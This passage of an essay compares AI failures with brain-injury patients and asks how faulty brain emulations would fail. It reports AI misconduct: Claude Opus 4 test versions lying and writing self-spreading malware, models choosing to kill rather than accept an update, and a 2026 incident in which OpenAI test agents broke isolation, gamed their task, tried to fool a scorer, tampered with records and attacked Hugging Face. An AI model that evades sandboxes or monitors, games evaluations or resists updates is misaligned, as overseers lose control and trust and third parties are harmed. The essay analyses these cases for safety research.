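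Burns told CBS News that the tumour might have released urges the man already had. *Pedophilia and Temporal Lobe Disturbances* makes a similar suggestion about two other men, one of whom had frontotemporal dementia. Reviews of such cases have concluded that most involve a general loss of restraint rather than a new sexual interest. If so, the disease mainly removed these men's restraint on desires they already had. That resembles the view that a language model retains villainous characters from pre-training, which the Assistant character normally suppresses.

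The best figures come from studies of dopamine agonists, drugs that relieve the symptoms of Parkinson's disease by imitating the brain chemical dopamine. In a study of 3,090 patients by Daniel Weintraub and colleagues (2010), about 5% had a gambling problem. About 17% of those taking the drugs had at least one of four compulsions (gambling, shopping, sex or binge eating), compared with 7% of the other patients. Some people who develop a gambling problem on these drugs had never gambled before, and the urge usually fades when doctors reduce or stop the drug. Most people who take the drugs develop no such problem, so the patient's own makeup must matter too.

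Wang and colleagues did something comparable to giving the drugs when they turned up the "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o. This general change in activity altered particular kinds of conduct, but it left the model's parameters unchanged and its effect would end when they stopped. Chatbots that keep betting on a losing slot machine look more like the gamblers but are a weaker match, because half of the prompts in the experiment that Schulz and Scheuber discuss told the chatbots that the machine might have hidden patterns, which is the sort of belief that keeps people gambling.

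### What the patients have lost

The table sets the pairs side by side. In each cell the patient comes before the semicolon and the model after it.

| Patient; model | Trigger and cause | Duration and reversal | Insight | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulation; invented facts | Damaged check on memory; question beyond the model's knowledge | Often months; often one conversation | Little; varies with the question | Partial |
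| Split-brain explanation; false account of own reasoning | Cut connection; no access to the process described | Permanent; lasting unless retrained | None; little | Close |
| Receptive aphasia; fluent error | Stroke; inaccurate knowledge | Partial recovery; until corrected | Often poor; varies | Weak |
| Perseveration; repetition loop | Frontal damage; model's own output | Often years; until new input | Sometimes; sometimes | Weak |
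| Utilisation behaviour; code in reply to a placeholder | Everyday objects, frontal damage; rare format, habit from pre-training | Often lasting; one reply | Little; unknown | Partial |
| Dissociative identity disorder; persona switching | Disputed; text in the conversation | Years; usually one conversation | Varies; varies | Unclear |
| EVR; model retrained to comply | Removed tissue; changed parameters | Permanent; further training may reverse it | Knows the rules; still registers harm | Close in pattern |
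| Gambling on dopamine drugs; amplified internal feature | Drug; added activity | Until the drug stops; until the change stops | Often some; unknown | Close in pattern |

For nearly all the patients, a doctor can point to a stroke, a tumour, an operation or a drug. But a model that refuses to help a poisoner can help him after reading a meaningless suffix, with no change to its parameters. The patients who best match a failure of values, EVR and the gamblers, resemble models that researchers had altered. They are much poorer counterparts for an intact model that fails because of text it has read.

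That difference is smaller than it looks, though, because ordinary things often set off a patient's behaviour too. Lhermitte's patients needed only to see a pair of glasses, because earlier brain damage had made them react that way. A model's training may play the same part as the damage, if it never built the check that a healthy brain has. "Intact" would then mean only that nobody has harmed the model since training, and we would be comparing healthy people with a system that has lacked something from the start. Qi and colleagues retrained a model to stop partway through a harmful reply, which suggests that developers can supply at least some of what is missing.

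Defenders of the models can also reply that human values depend on separate parts, any of which can fail while the others keep working. Before his operation, EVR held his values as firmly as most people do, yet the surgery removed much of his ability to act on them and left his knowledge intact. So when a little training removes a model's refusals but not its knowledge of harm, we can't conclude that the refusals were never real values, because the same reasoning would imply that EVR's values weren't real before his operation.

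EVR's case is a good answer to anyone who thinks that describing a value and acting on it must go together, but it doesn't show that any particular model holds human values. After the operation, EVR could describe prudence and loyalty but no longer reliably acted on them, so he did not hold those values in the sense that matters for safety. An unaltered model that knows a request is harmful but complies because of a few odd words is more like EVR after his operation than before it. His case shows that this kind of failure also occurs in humans, but it is still a reason to worry, as EVR's family had good reason to worry about his business decisions.

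## Do failures on unusual inputs imply alien values in ordinary use?

Most conversations with an AI assistant go well. That could be because the assistant wants to help people and avoid harming them, or because it has stranger drives that lead to the same behavior in familiar conditions but different behavior in others. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for the stranger drives on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* page. They point out that we can tell the two apart only in edge cases, because either kind of AI would be helpful in a typical case.

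Some people compare AI training to evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, and for most of prehistory our ancestors did that reasonably well. They mostly wanted things that tended to produce children, such as sex, but someone watching them might have concluded that they wanted as many children as possible. Birth rates collapsed once people had reliable birth control, which exposed a mismatch between what people wanted and what selection favoured that had existed for thousands of generations.

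Yudkowsky and Soares think AI behavior in edge cases looks bad. In 2025 tests, an early version of Claude Opus 4 lied about its goals and tried to write self-spreading malware, though Anthropic reported that the released version rarely did anything so extreme. Anthropic also constructed a hypothetical scenario in which nine out of ten models were willing to kill a person rather than accept an update, or at least acted as if they were. A user reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, playing *Minecraft*, kept walling other players into a small box to protect them from threats.

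Humans also lie and try to preserve themselves, so neither behavior is very alien. The behavior in the *Minecraft* story is more alien, because few people would protect a friend by walling him in, but the model may just have misunderstood what protecting someone involves.

The argument also has to show that a system's failures on unusual inputs reveal what drives its behaviour on ordinary ones. If a kind man tramples other people while escaping from a burning theatre, we learn that fear can overwhelm his kindness, but we wouldn't conclude that he had been faking it at home. Birth control is different because it revealed that the desire for sex had been driving people's behaviour all along. If AI failures are like the trampling, we can learn little from them about ordinary use, but if they are like birth control, they show what was behind the good behaviour from the start.

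### Patterns that people cannot see

Image classifiers provide the best technical evidence that an AI's failures on unusual inputs can reveal what it relies on in ordinary use. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that adversarial images fool classifiers by altering patterns that people cannot see but that classifiers also use on ordinary images.

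They define a feature as any number computed from an image, such as how furry it looks. Suppose a classifier has to tell cats from dogs. Let y be +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, and let f(x) be the value of the feature in image x, scaled so that it averages zero. The feature is useful if

average of y × f(x) > 0,

which means that it tends to be higher in cats than in dogs. It is robust if the average stays above zero even when an opponent makes a small change to each image, chosen to push y × f(x) as low as possible. A feature that passes the first test and fails the second is useful but not robust. For example, a faint texture that measures +0.5 in every cat and −0.5 in every dog separates them perfectly. But if an invisible change to the pixels can shift the measurement by 1, anyone can give a cat the reading of a dog.

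Ordinary training rewards a classifier only for accuracy, so relying on ears and tails earns no more reward than relying on a faint texture that predicts the label just as well.

To show that classifiers use such textures, the researchers took photographs from a standard set with ten categories. They gave each photograph a new label and altered it very slightly until a trained network classified it that way. A photograph of a dog might now be labeled "cat", although a person would still see only a dog. They then trained a new network only on these relabeled pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels. They repeated the experiment with larger pictures from ImageNet.

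| Pictures used for training | Accuracy on ordinary photographs, ten-category set | Accuracy on ordinary photographs, ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new label fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most surprising. In that version, every dog might be labeled "cat", so a network that learned from the visible animals would have called real dogs cats and scored close to zero. The new network scored 43.7% on ordinary photographs, where guessing would give 10%. It must therefore have learned from the faint alterations, and those alterations must have contained patterns that real cats and dogs have.

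The same idea explains why an image altered to fool one network often fools others. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the mislabelled pictures. The original network's adversarial images most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these pictures, as one would expect if those designs had picked up the same invisible patterns as the original network.

Other researchers published replies to Ilyas and colleagues. Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial images that don't fool other networks and from which a new network can't learn to classify anything. These images exploit a quirk of one network, so they really are bugs. Gabriel Goh found that when the new labels were random, a little information about the visible animals leaked into the training set, which explains a small part of the accuracy. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020),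 even researchers who had doubted the main result replicated and extended it. Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial images can have other causes. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) offers a rival explanation, based on how networks pack many features into a limited number of neurons.

When an unusual input exploits a bug, the failure shows how the system breaks but little about how it normally works. If the input instead exploits a useful pattern, the failure reveals something about ordinary use, because the system relies on that pattern there too. Adversarial images of both kinds exist, so a strange failure doesn't show by itself whether a bug or a useful pattern caused it.

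Nobody has run a comparable experiment on values. Jailbreaks that change only the form of a request suggest that an assistant's refusals may depend partly on some pattern in the wording, but they don't show that its ordinary refusals depend on that pattern. To test that, researchers would have to find the pattern and then check whether a model trained on it alone refuses ordinary harmful requests.

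One result of the experiment is less helpful to Yudkowsky and Soares, because the invisible patterns worked on photographs that the new networks had never seen. The network trained on ImageNet pictures with random new labels got 87.9% of ordinary photographs right, although it had learned mostly from patterns people can't see.

### Counting the good surprises

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith bases his reply to Yudkowsky and Soares on this kind of reliability. He wrote it shortly before joining Anthropic, though he says he spoke only for himself.

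Carlsmith doubts that evolution is a good guide to AI training. Natural selection could not have made our ancestors care about spreading their genes as such, because they had no concept of genes. Language models, by contrast, learn early in pre-training what people mean by honesty and harm. He acknowledges that a model could understand these concepts and be indifferent to them, but he thinks that learning them so early makes them more likely to shape the model's eventual goals.

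He also accuses pessimists of counting the evidence selectively. They treat Sydney's declarations of love and threats as a sign that it is hard to give AI good values, without treating the rarity of such episodes as a sign that it is easy. Assistants constantly get requests that their developers did not foresee, and the fact that they handle most of them well should also count as evidence.

Bayes' rule shows how much each should count. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose someone starts with even odds between alien drives and human-like values, then sees a failure that is four times as likely under alien drives. The odds become 4 to 1 in favour of alien drives. The assistant then handles a hundred new situations well, and each success is 0.99 times as likely under alien drives as under human-like values. The odds become

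4 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 4 × 0.37 ≈ 1.5 to 1.

The probability of alien drives rose from 50% to 80%, then fell to about 59%. Another 38 successes would bring it back to 50%.

The two ratios depend on each other. If, in any given situation, failure is four times as likely under alien drives as under human-like values, and success is 0.99 times as likely, then the assistant fails about once in 75 situations under alien drives and once in 300 under human-like values. When failures are much rarer, each success is much weaker evidence. If an assistant with human-like values failed only once in a million situations, and one with alien drives four times in a million, it would take about 460,000 successes to cancel out a single failure, and a popular assistant has that many conversations in a day.

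These calculations assume that each observation is independent, which is rarely true. An assistant that politely declines to write one threatening letter will probably decline the next, whatever its drives are. If the hundred situations were small variations on ten, they would count as roughly ten successes, and the odds would fall only to about 3.6 to 1. Failures can overlap too. Six independent failures would raise the odds from even to 4,096 to 1, but six examples of one bad habit would raise them little more than a single example would.

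How people find failures also affects what we can infer from them. Suppose a strange failure happens once in 10,000 conversations under alien drives and once in 40,000 under human-like values. In a million conversations, we would expect about 100 failures in the first case and 25 in the second, so somebody would almost certainly post a shocking screenshot in either case. The existence of a screenshot is therefore almost no evidence for alien drives, even though a failure in any given conversation is four times as likely under them. We would need to know how often failures happen, which collections of striking cases don't show.

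The ratio of four is also far too high for some failures. A glitch token, for instance, would probably confuse a model whatever its values were. And if a system behaves well only because it suspects it is being tested, its successes are no evidence against alien drives. Carlsmith treats this kind of deliberate deception as a separate problem, and he is very worried about it.

### How exact do an AI's values have to be?

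Carlsmith thinks it plausible that present training methods produce alien drives. He disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares mainly about how much those drives would matter. He argues that their case for disaster depends on AI values having to be exactly right, which is true only of some kinds of AI.

One kind of AI has goals for the distant future and enough power to pursue them as fully as possible. Carlsmith accepts, for the sake of argument, that even slightly wrong goals could then lead to a world that people would find worthless. Such an AI would also have a reason to seize power, because power helps achieve almost any goal.

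He would rather have developers build an AI that follows instructions and refuses to deceive people, to resist being shut down or to take control. Such an AI needs to recognise forbidden actions and reject them, which is more like classifying images than designing a perfect world. Image classifiers make mistakes on adversarial images that people wouldn't make, but they are still reliable enough to be useful, even on new kinds of photograph.

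Carlsmith imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. If the AI could gain power by lying, that lie might still violate schmonesty. People's ideas of honesty also differ slightly. Two friends might disagree about whether praising a terrible present is dishonest, but both would still refuse to forge a signature. Showing that an AI would do something odd on some input therefore falls well short of showing that it would seize power on an input it is likely to receive.

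Carlsmith concedes that strange motives make an AI harder to predict, and that its goals may lead it to look for a way around any rule. An AI that won't lie, for instance, might look for a plan that misleads people without technically lying. He also grants that it is hard to decide how strong a prohibition should be, since an AI will break a weak one under pressure and an excessively strong one makes it too cautious to be useful. And he accepts that the AI must be far more reliable than image software. A classifier that mislabels one photograph in a thousand may be a good product, but nobody should accept an AI that tries to seize power once in every thousand opportunities. Carlsmith calls it "an extremely scary situation" if powerful AI systems have alien motives by default, and he wants people to try very hard not to depend on such systems being safe.

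### The most face-like image

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, made a related argument about faces. People notice at once if a face has a missing nose or a third eye, yet nobody could write down everything that makes a face look right. Networks learned it anyway, well enough to generate faces that pass for photographs. If networks can learn something this intricate, perhaps they can also learn human values closely enough.

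Soares replied that generating a typical face is different from searching for the image that a network rates as most face-like. The highest-scoring image is unlikely to look like a face, because the search will find images that the network wrongly scores highly. In his view, a powerful AI acting on learned values would be more like the search, since it would look for the future that scores highest on those values.

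When an AI searches for the best plan, the harm done by errors in its scoring depends on how common very large errors are compared with very good plans. Suppose an AI scores each plan as its real worth plus an error, and picks the plan with the highest score. If worth and error are independent and both follow a bell curve around zero with the same spread, then on average half of the winning plan's score is real worth. A wider search still finds better plans, even though their scores overstate their worth. But if very large errors are much more common than plans of very great worth, a wide enough search will almost always pick a plan whose score is mostly error. There is some evidence of this for image scores, since networks confidently accept pictures that look like static to a person, but nobody has measured it for values.

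GPT-5's writing may be a mild example. Yudkowsky and Soares mention that it sometimes writes tortured prose that other language models rate as excellent. If its developers trained it to score well with an AI judge, it may have learned to write what the judge rates highly instead of what readers like. Yudkowsky and Soares don't say whether this is the cause.

Carlsmith similarly thinks an AI needs a much less accurate idea of a cat to recognise one in a new photograph than to create the most cat-like image possible. Grace's argument is therefore stronger for an AI that only has to reject forbidden actions, and Soares's is stronger for one that tries to maximise what it values.

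The two tasks are hard to separate, though. An AI that tries hard to achieve something will search through plans until it finds one that its own rules allow. Suppose one in every 10,000 plans it considers is harmful but wrongly allowed by those rules. If it considers ten plans, it has about a 0.1% chance of finding such a plan, but if it considers 100,000, it will find about ten. This search is much like the one that finds adversarial images, except that the AI is searching against its own rules.

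### How rare are the edges?

An AI's strange behavior on inputs unlike its training data would matter less if it seldom received such inputs. Most pictures that people give an image classifier are ordinary, but some people deliberately search for inputs that make language models misbehave. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the best jailbreakers often break a new model within hours of its release. An input that would come up by chance once in a billion conversations can come up every day once someone finds and shares it.

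A more capable AI may also encounter unusual inputs without anyone deliberately supplying them. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligent AI would constantly be in situations unlike those it was trained on, because it would have many more options. Carlsmith answers that developers could keep an AI in settings where it has no opportunity to do serious harm while they make it more capable, then train and test it at its new level before giving it important work. This would help only if those settings were secure.

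In July 2026 such a setting failed at OpenAI. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who work at the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, describe the failure in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit known software weaknesses and had started tens of thousands of agents, which are copies of a model that work on a task by themselves for hours or days. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Around 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

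The agents reached this situation partly because many of their tasks were impossible to solve in the required way. The test's designers estimate that between 30% and 40% were. Agents with impossible tasks kept trying other things, and a few of those things led them to the other agents. After that, each newcomer could read what the others had learned. The agents were in effect searching for situations unlike those in their training, and any agent that found one could lead others to it.

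Most of the agents that OpenAI started never joined the attack. But of the 533 on the message board while the attack was growing, more than 90% soon took part. This shows that a rare situation can produce the same misconduct hundreds of times once it arises. The 533 agents are not independent pieces of evidence about the models' values, though, because nearly all of them were copies of one model reading the same messages.

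The incident was unusually large but not the only one. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented 44 cases of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions, drawn from work with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Nobody has published how many times agents ran without such an incident, so we can't calculate a rate from the 44 cases.

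### What did the agents want?

The agents were trying to pass a test, and they soon found a way to get the answers without solving the tasks. But they believed that an automated scorer would read the records of their work and disqualify them for cheating. According to Wijk and colleagues, most of the agents' effort went into ways to fool this scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. At least a fifth of the agents the investigators studied showed a clear interest in tampering with their own records. OpenAI wasn't actually using a scorer that read those records, so the agents could have gotten full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

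The agents also tried to help each other. Some ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own task but would give the others useful information. Cotra writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that they often pressured one another into these sacrifices "in a very human way". Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes an agent whose reasoning included the line "We should obey collective". The agent tried to postpone the experiment but was apparently persuaded.

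The agents' motives sound familiar, since students cheat to pass exams and people break rules out of loyalty to a group. Their sacrifices look less noble, and perhaps more rational, because the agents recruiting others looked for ones with little time left, and told at least one that it had no chance of passing anyway. Even so, the behaviour has some unfamiliar features. A student wants a good mark because it will get him something later, whereas these agents had nothing obvious to gain from a pass once their run was over. Few people would go to such trouble over a test with no obvious later benefit, or give up their own result within hours for strangers they knew only by code names.

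The evidence about motives is also second-hand. The agents wrote their reasoning in words learned from people, so they would probably describe even a strange drive in familiar terms. The investigators could not read all of this reasoning and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to analyse it. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. Wijk calls the AI analysis "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. OpenAI also set the terms of the investigation, which did not cover how training had produced the behaviour. One researcher noted that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate with other agents in some cases, which might explain some of the loyalty without any attachment to peers.

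The attack on Hugging Face fits Carlsmith's earlier claim that when AI systems misbehaved, they were mostly pursuing goals that people can understand, such as finishing the task, rather than strange goals of their own. But a drive to get a passing score also fits what Yudkowsky and Soares predict, because it leads to honest work whenever the task is possible and doing it is the easiest way to pass. It differs visibly from a commitment to honest work only when those conditions fail, as when the task is impossible. Whether we call such a drive alien depends on whether we focus on the wish to pass, which people share, or on how completely it displaced everything else.

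OpenAI could learn more by giving the same models the same impossible tasks, but letting them report that a task can't be done and giving them full marks when that is true. If the models stopped cheating, that would suggest their goal had been to pass and they had found no honest way to do it. If they kept working against the scorer, their motives would look much stranger.

For safety, whether the agents refused matters more than their motives. Carlsmith hopes that an AI with odd drives will still reject actions of this kind when it has the chance. The agents realised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but more than 90% of those on the board joined in anyway. The setting was permissive in some ways, because they were supposed to be hacking something and OpenAI had deliberately turned off GPT-5.6 Sol's usual safeguards against hacking. Cotra still judges that the incident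 was more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to AI systems taking control.

At least one agent refused to join the attack on Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the version of the report posted on LessWrong, describes how this agent worked out what another agent was doing and judged it malicious. The agent that refused was probably a copy of the same model as most of the attackers, so the model was capable of refusing, but it seldom did.

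## How would an inaccurate brain emulation fail?

The argument's third premise is that an emulated brain would fail only in the ways that people do. Even if that were true of a perfect copy, the first human emulations would probably contain mistakes, and some of those mistakes might cause failures that no living brain can have. Nobody has emulated a human brain, so predictions about a faulty emulation rest mostly on how drugs and injuries affect people, and on early models of worms and flies.

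### The wiring and the rules

Emulating a brain requires scanning its structure and finding the rules by which its neurons work. A scan records which neurons connect to which, through junctions called synapses, and roughly how strong each connection is. Present scanning methods destroy the brain, because technicians must chemically preserve it and cut it into extremely thin slices before imaging it. The rules include firing dynamics and update rules. Firing dynamics determine how a neuron responds to signals from moment to moment, such as how much input makes it fire. Update rules determine how neurons and synapses change with experience, which is how a brain learns.

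A perfect scan without the rules would be like a file of a language model's parameters without the program that runs them. The roundworm *C. elegans* shows the problem on a small scale. It has about 300 neurons, and biologists published a map of their connections in 1986. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes a later experiment in which researchers used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and measured how signals spread between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often differed from what the map predicted, because neurons also influence one another through chemicals that act outside the synapses.

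The neuroscientist Randal Koene took part in the workshop behind the best-known plan for brain emulation. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's interview *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014), he objected that the original white paper dealt almost entirely with scanning and did not explicitly address how to work out what an unknown system does. Scanning is also at an early stage. The largest piece of human brain mapped down to its synapses is about a cubic millimetre, and people have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

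### From a parts list to a person

The plan that came out of the workshop, by Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, sets out levels of success.

| Level | Name | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Parts list | An inventory of the brain's components and how they interact |
| 1b | Complete scan | A detailed three-dimensional image of a whole brain |
| 2 | Brain database | The scan and the parts list combined |
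| 3 | Functional emulation | Activity typical of a brain, such as sleeping or waking patterns |
| 4 | Species-generic emulation | The full range of human behaviour and learning, but nobody in particular |
| 5 | Individual emulation | Activity more like the original brain's than any other's, with most of its memories and skills |
| 6a | Person emulation | The ability to fill a social role and, at the limit, to pass for the original among people who knew them |
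| 6b | Mind emulation | Conscious experience of the same kind |
| 6c | Personal identity emulation | Being a continuation of the same person |

An emulation chosen because its owner is trustworthy would have to reach at least level 5. But level 5 only requires the emulation to resemble its owner more than it resembles anyone else. After brain surgery, the businessman EVR still reasoned well about right and wrong, but he ruined himself. He presumably still resembled his old self more than he resembled anyone else. So an emulation of EVR as he was before the operation could behave as he did afterward and arguably still count as a success. None of the levels specifically requires the person's values to survive.

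An emulation also doesn't have to do exactly what its original would have done. Brains are noisy, and tiny differences can grow, so Sandberg and Bostrom ask only that an emulation stay within the range of behavior expected from the original. A tester who sees an unusual choice therefore can't immediately tell whether the emulation is faulty.

### What different errors would do

The likely effects of an error depend on what the emulators got wrong. The failures below are all inferences, since nobody has observed them in an emulated person.

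The scan might miss chemistry that matters. Electron microscopes show the shape of a synapse but little about the molecules in it, so two synapses that look alike may respond differently to the same signal. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that the details stop mattering below some scale, as a programmer can ignore the electric currents in a chip. If no such scale exists, emulation will not work. Most people at the workshop expected the scale to lie between whole firing neurons and the concentrations of chemicals inside them, but two thought that emulators might need to model protein complexes, at least at first.

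Suppose emulators have to guess the strengths of a neuron's 10,000 synapses, which are all about equally strong, and each guess is typically off by 10%. If the errors are random, they mostly cancel, and the neuron's total input is off by about

10% ÷ √10,000 = 0.1%.

If a missing molecule makes every synapse 10% too strong, a neuron's total input is also 10% too strong. The same arithmetic makes coordinated changes to an image much more effective than random ones at fooling a classifier. It suggests that an emulation could tolerate many small random scanning errors and still go badly wrong because of one systematic omission.

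In the comments below *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a 2026 critique of a claim about fly emulation, one reader gave LSD as an example of a systematic change. About a ten-thousandth of a gram can transform a person's experience for hours without any rewiring. Another reader replied that LSD has clear effects even on small groups of neurons in a dish, so people building an emulation could catch an error that large by testing small groups. Such tests would catch an error that is always present, but the first reader had also pointed out that a missing chemical pathway might make no difference until something activates it. An emulation that lacked the effects of a stress hormone might behave exactly like the original person in a quiet office but very differently in an emergency.

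The emulators might also leave out the update rules, so that the synapses stay frozen. Most current brain models have frozen synapses. A frozen emulation of a person might talk sensibly for seconds or minutes, but it could never form a lasting memory. The nearest human case is Henry Molaison, who lost most of his ability to form new memories after an operation for epilepsy in 1953. He could hold a conversation but forgot it soon afterwards. Unlike a fully frozen emulation, he could still learn some skills with practice, such as drawing while looking in a mirror. Experience could not corrupt a frozen emulation's values, which would be an advantage for safety, but the emulation also could not learn that a plan had hurt someone or remember a promise.

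Wrong update rules are more worrying because the emulation might seem well at first. Antidepressants can change how people respond emotionally, benzodiazepines (a class of sedatives) make it harder to form new memories, and lack of sleep makes people retain less. An emulation whose synapses changed slightly too easily or not easily enough might therefore drift, as people sometimes do during long-term drug use. It would remain recognisable, but its moods, habits and eventually its personality would change.

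Suppose, using invented numbers, that a fault in how an emulation learns shifts some trait, such as willingness to take risks, by 0.1% a day in the same direction. After a week the change is 0.7%, which no personality test would pick up, but after a year it is 44%, because 1.001³⁶⁵ ≈ 1.44. A short trial could therefore miss the fault. If the daily errors were random, they would typically add up to only about 2% in a year.

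### Are firing dynamics more forgiving?

Some people who think about emulation expect mistakes in firing dynamics to matter less than mistakes in update rules. People can lose a lot of brain tissue to injury or surgery and still think and speak, whereas small chemical changes affect memory and mood. If that is right, a roughly correct model of firing would be enough for coherent thought, and the danger would come from how the emulation changed over time.

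The contrast seems too neat. A patient who has lost brain tissue still has billions of neurons that fire normally, so the injury shows only that a brain can do without some of its parts, not that it could cope if every neuron fired slightly wrongly. Anaesthetics alter firing throughout the brain, and people lose consciousness within a minute. Sandberg and Bostrom also mention an experiment in which stimulating single neurons influenced an animal's sensory decisions. The evidence from drugs is confounded too, because most drugs that affect learning also affect how neurons signal from moment to moment.

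For safety, the important difference between these errors may be how soon they show. An emulation with badly wrong firing dynamics would probably produce something like a seizure, a coma or nonsense as soon as someone switched it on, but one with wrong update rules could pass its first tests and be in a responsible job before anyone noticed the error.

Either kind of mistake might also put the emulation in a state that no living brain could enter. Neurons in a seizure eventually run short of energy and stop firing, and a living brain has ways to keep its synapses from strengthening without limit. An emulation has such limits only if someone programs them in. Nobody knows how a person would behave with synapses far stronger than biology permits, and experience with patients would help little in predicting it. An emulation in such a state could fail in ways as alien as any failure of a language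 model.

### Worms, flies and a sphinx

The most complete attempts at emulation so far are of the worm. OpenWorm, a volunteer project begun in 2011, models the worm's neurons and muscles and can make a virtual worm crawl. Its developers compare the simulated movement with recordings of real worms. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, signals in OpenWorm pass from the neurons to the body but not back again. BAAIWorm (2024) added feedback from the body to the neurons. It models 136 of the neurons in detail, and its virtual worm zigzags towards a chemical as real worms do. Its builders checked five types of neuron against electrical recordings, and compared the correlations between different neurons' activity with those measured in living worms.

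These are serious checks, but they concern one behaviour over a short time. Real worms learn to approach smells they associate with food, whereas BAAIWorm's synapses don't change with experience. BAAIWorm also models worms in general rather than one particular worm. As many as 40% to 50% of synaptic connections can differ between worms of the same age, and nobody knows how much that matters.

Another group trained artificial networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict the activity of a worm's neurons for up to about 20 seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate from these results that extending the prediction to about two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. Even two minutes is far shorter than a worm's life of about two weeks, and someone checking an emulated person for slow drift would need to predict behaviour over months.

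A fruit fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of how all of them are wired together. Each model neuron adds up incoming signals, which gradually leak away, and fires when the total passes a threshold. Although the model ignores the shapes of neurons and much of their chemistry, it predicted which neurons respond to certain tastes and touches and which circuits control feeding and grooming. A fly's wiring therefore reveals a lot about its immediate responses.

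In March 2026 Eon Systems, the company where Shiu is head of engineering, released a video of a virtual fly that walked, cleaned itself and ate. Its chief executive wrote, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that sugar or dust in the virtual world activates sensory neurons in Shiu's brain model. The model runs for 15 milliseconds, and the software then turns the activity of a few selected neurons into commands such as "turn" or "groom". Separate controllers, trained to move like a fly, carry out the commands. Eon Systems acknowledges that learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing, and that its staff chose some of the links between brain and body by hand.

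*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* objects that the controllers produce most of the behaviour seen in the video. A short script that made the fly groom when dusty, eat when it touched sugar and otherwise walk forward would have produced much the same video, so the video cannot show whether the brain model is accurate. In *The digital sphinx*, Bing Wen Brunton and her team at the University of Washington made the point by connecting a model of the worm's nervous system to a virtual fly's body. The fly walked after they trained an artificial network to translate between the two.

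In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Shiu agrees that Eon's fly is not a full copy and suggests that "digital twin" might be a better name. The article also says that Eon used reinforcement learning to join the parts, but Eon's own account describes controllers trained by imitation and links set by hand. If Eon's account is right, the sphinx does not exactly reconstruct what the company did, but the objection about the script still applies.

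The sphinx has weaknesses. The team suggests that a randomly connected network would have worked as well as the worm's, and reviewers asked them to test this. One reviewer noted that worms crawl by rhythmic movements and that walking is rhythmic too, so the worm's circuits may have helped the model walk. The same reviewer asked how the team could have discovered that the model was meaningless if they had not known it from the start. That question will be harder for anyone who builds an emulated person, because they will hope the copy is good.

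Zanichelli and colleagues report that the field lacks standard criteria for evaluating emulations. They want tests of behaviour in a body and of responses to deliberate interference, as well as predictions of neural activity. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, also called for agreed success criteria after the claim about the fly. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the online version of the report, summarises what counts as a minimal emulation. The summary covers the number and types of neurons, their wiring and the timing of their signals, but does not mention learning. A system could therefore meet that standard and still be unable to remember what happened a minute ago.

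The body may matter more than many emulators have assumed. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes a map of the fly's whole nervous system, published in June 2026. The map suggests that local circuits in the body share control of behaviour with the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed that an emulation needs only the brain and some parts of the body. If that assumption fails for people, an emulation could be inaccurate even with a perfect copy of the brain.

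### Abilities without motives

Developers might emulate part of a brain before they can emulate a whole one. Sandberg and Bostrom call a model of a subsystem or small region a partial brain emulation, and expect such models to be useful in themselves, for instance in designing AI. A company that wanted a good engineer might copy the regions involved in planning and spatial reasoning but leave out the deeper structures involved in fear, affection and reward.

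Such a system might have human abilities without human motives. Some patients who lost their drive came close to this, and they became idle rather than ruthless. In the 1980s the French neurologist Dominique Laplane described people with damage deep in the brain who sat for hours doing nothing and reported that their minds were empty. When someone prompted them, they could talk and solve problems much as before.

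An idle emulation would be safe but not very useful, so its developers would want to give it a goal. They would probably attach a trained component and reward the whole system for finished work. Its motives would then come from training, as the Assistant's do, and having planning circuits from a kind person would offer little protection. In the digital sphinx, too, all the learning happened in the part the researchers added.

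### Cheaper copies

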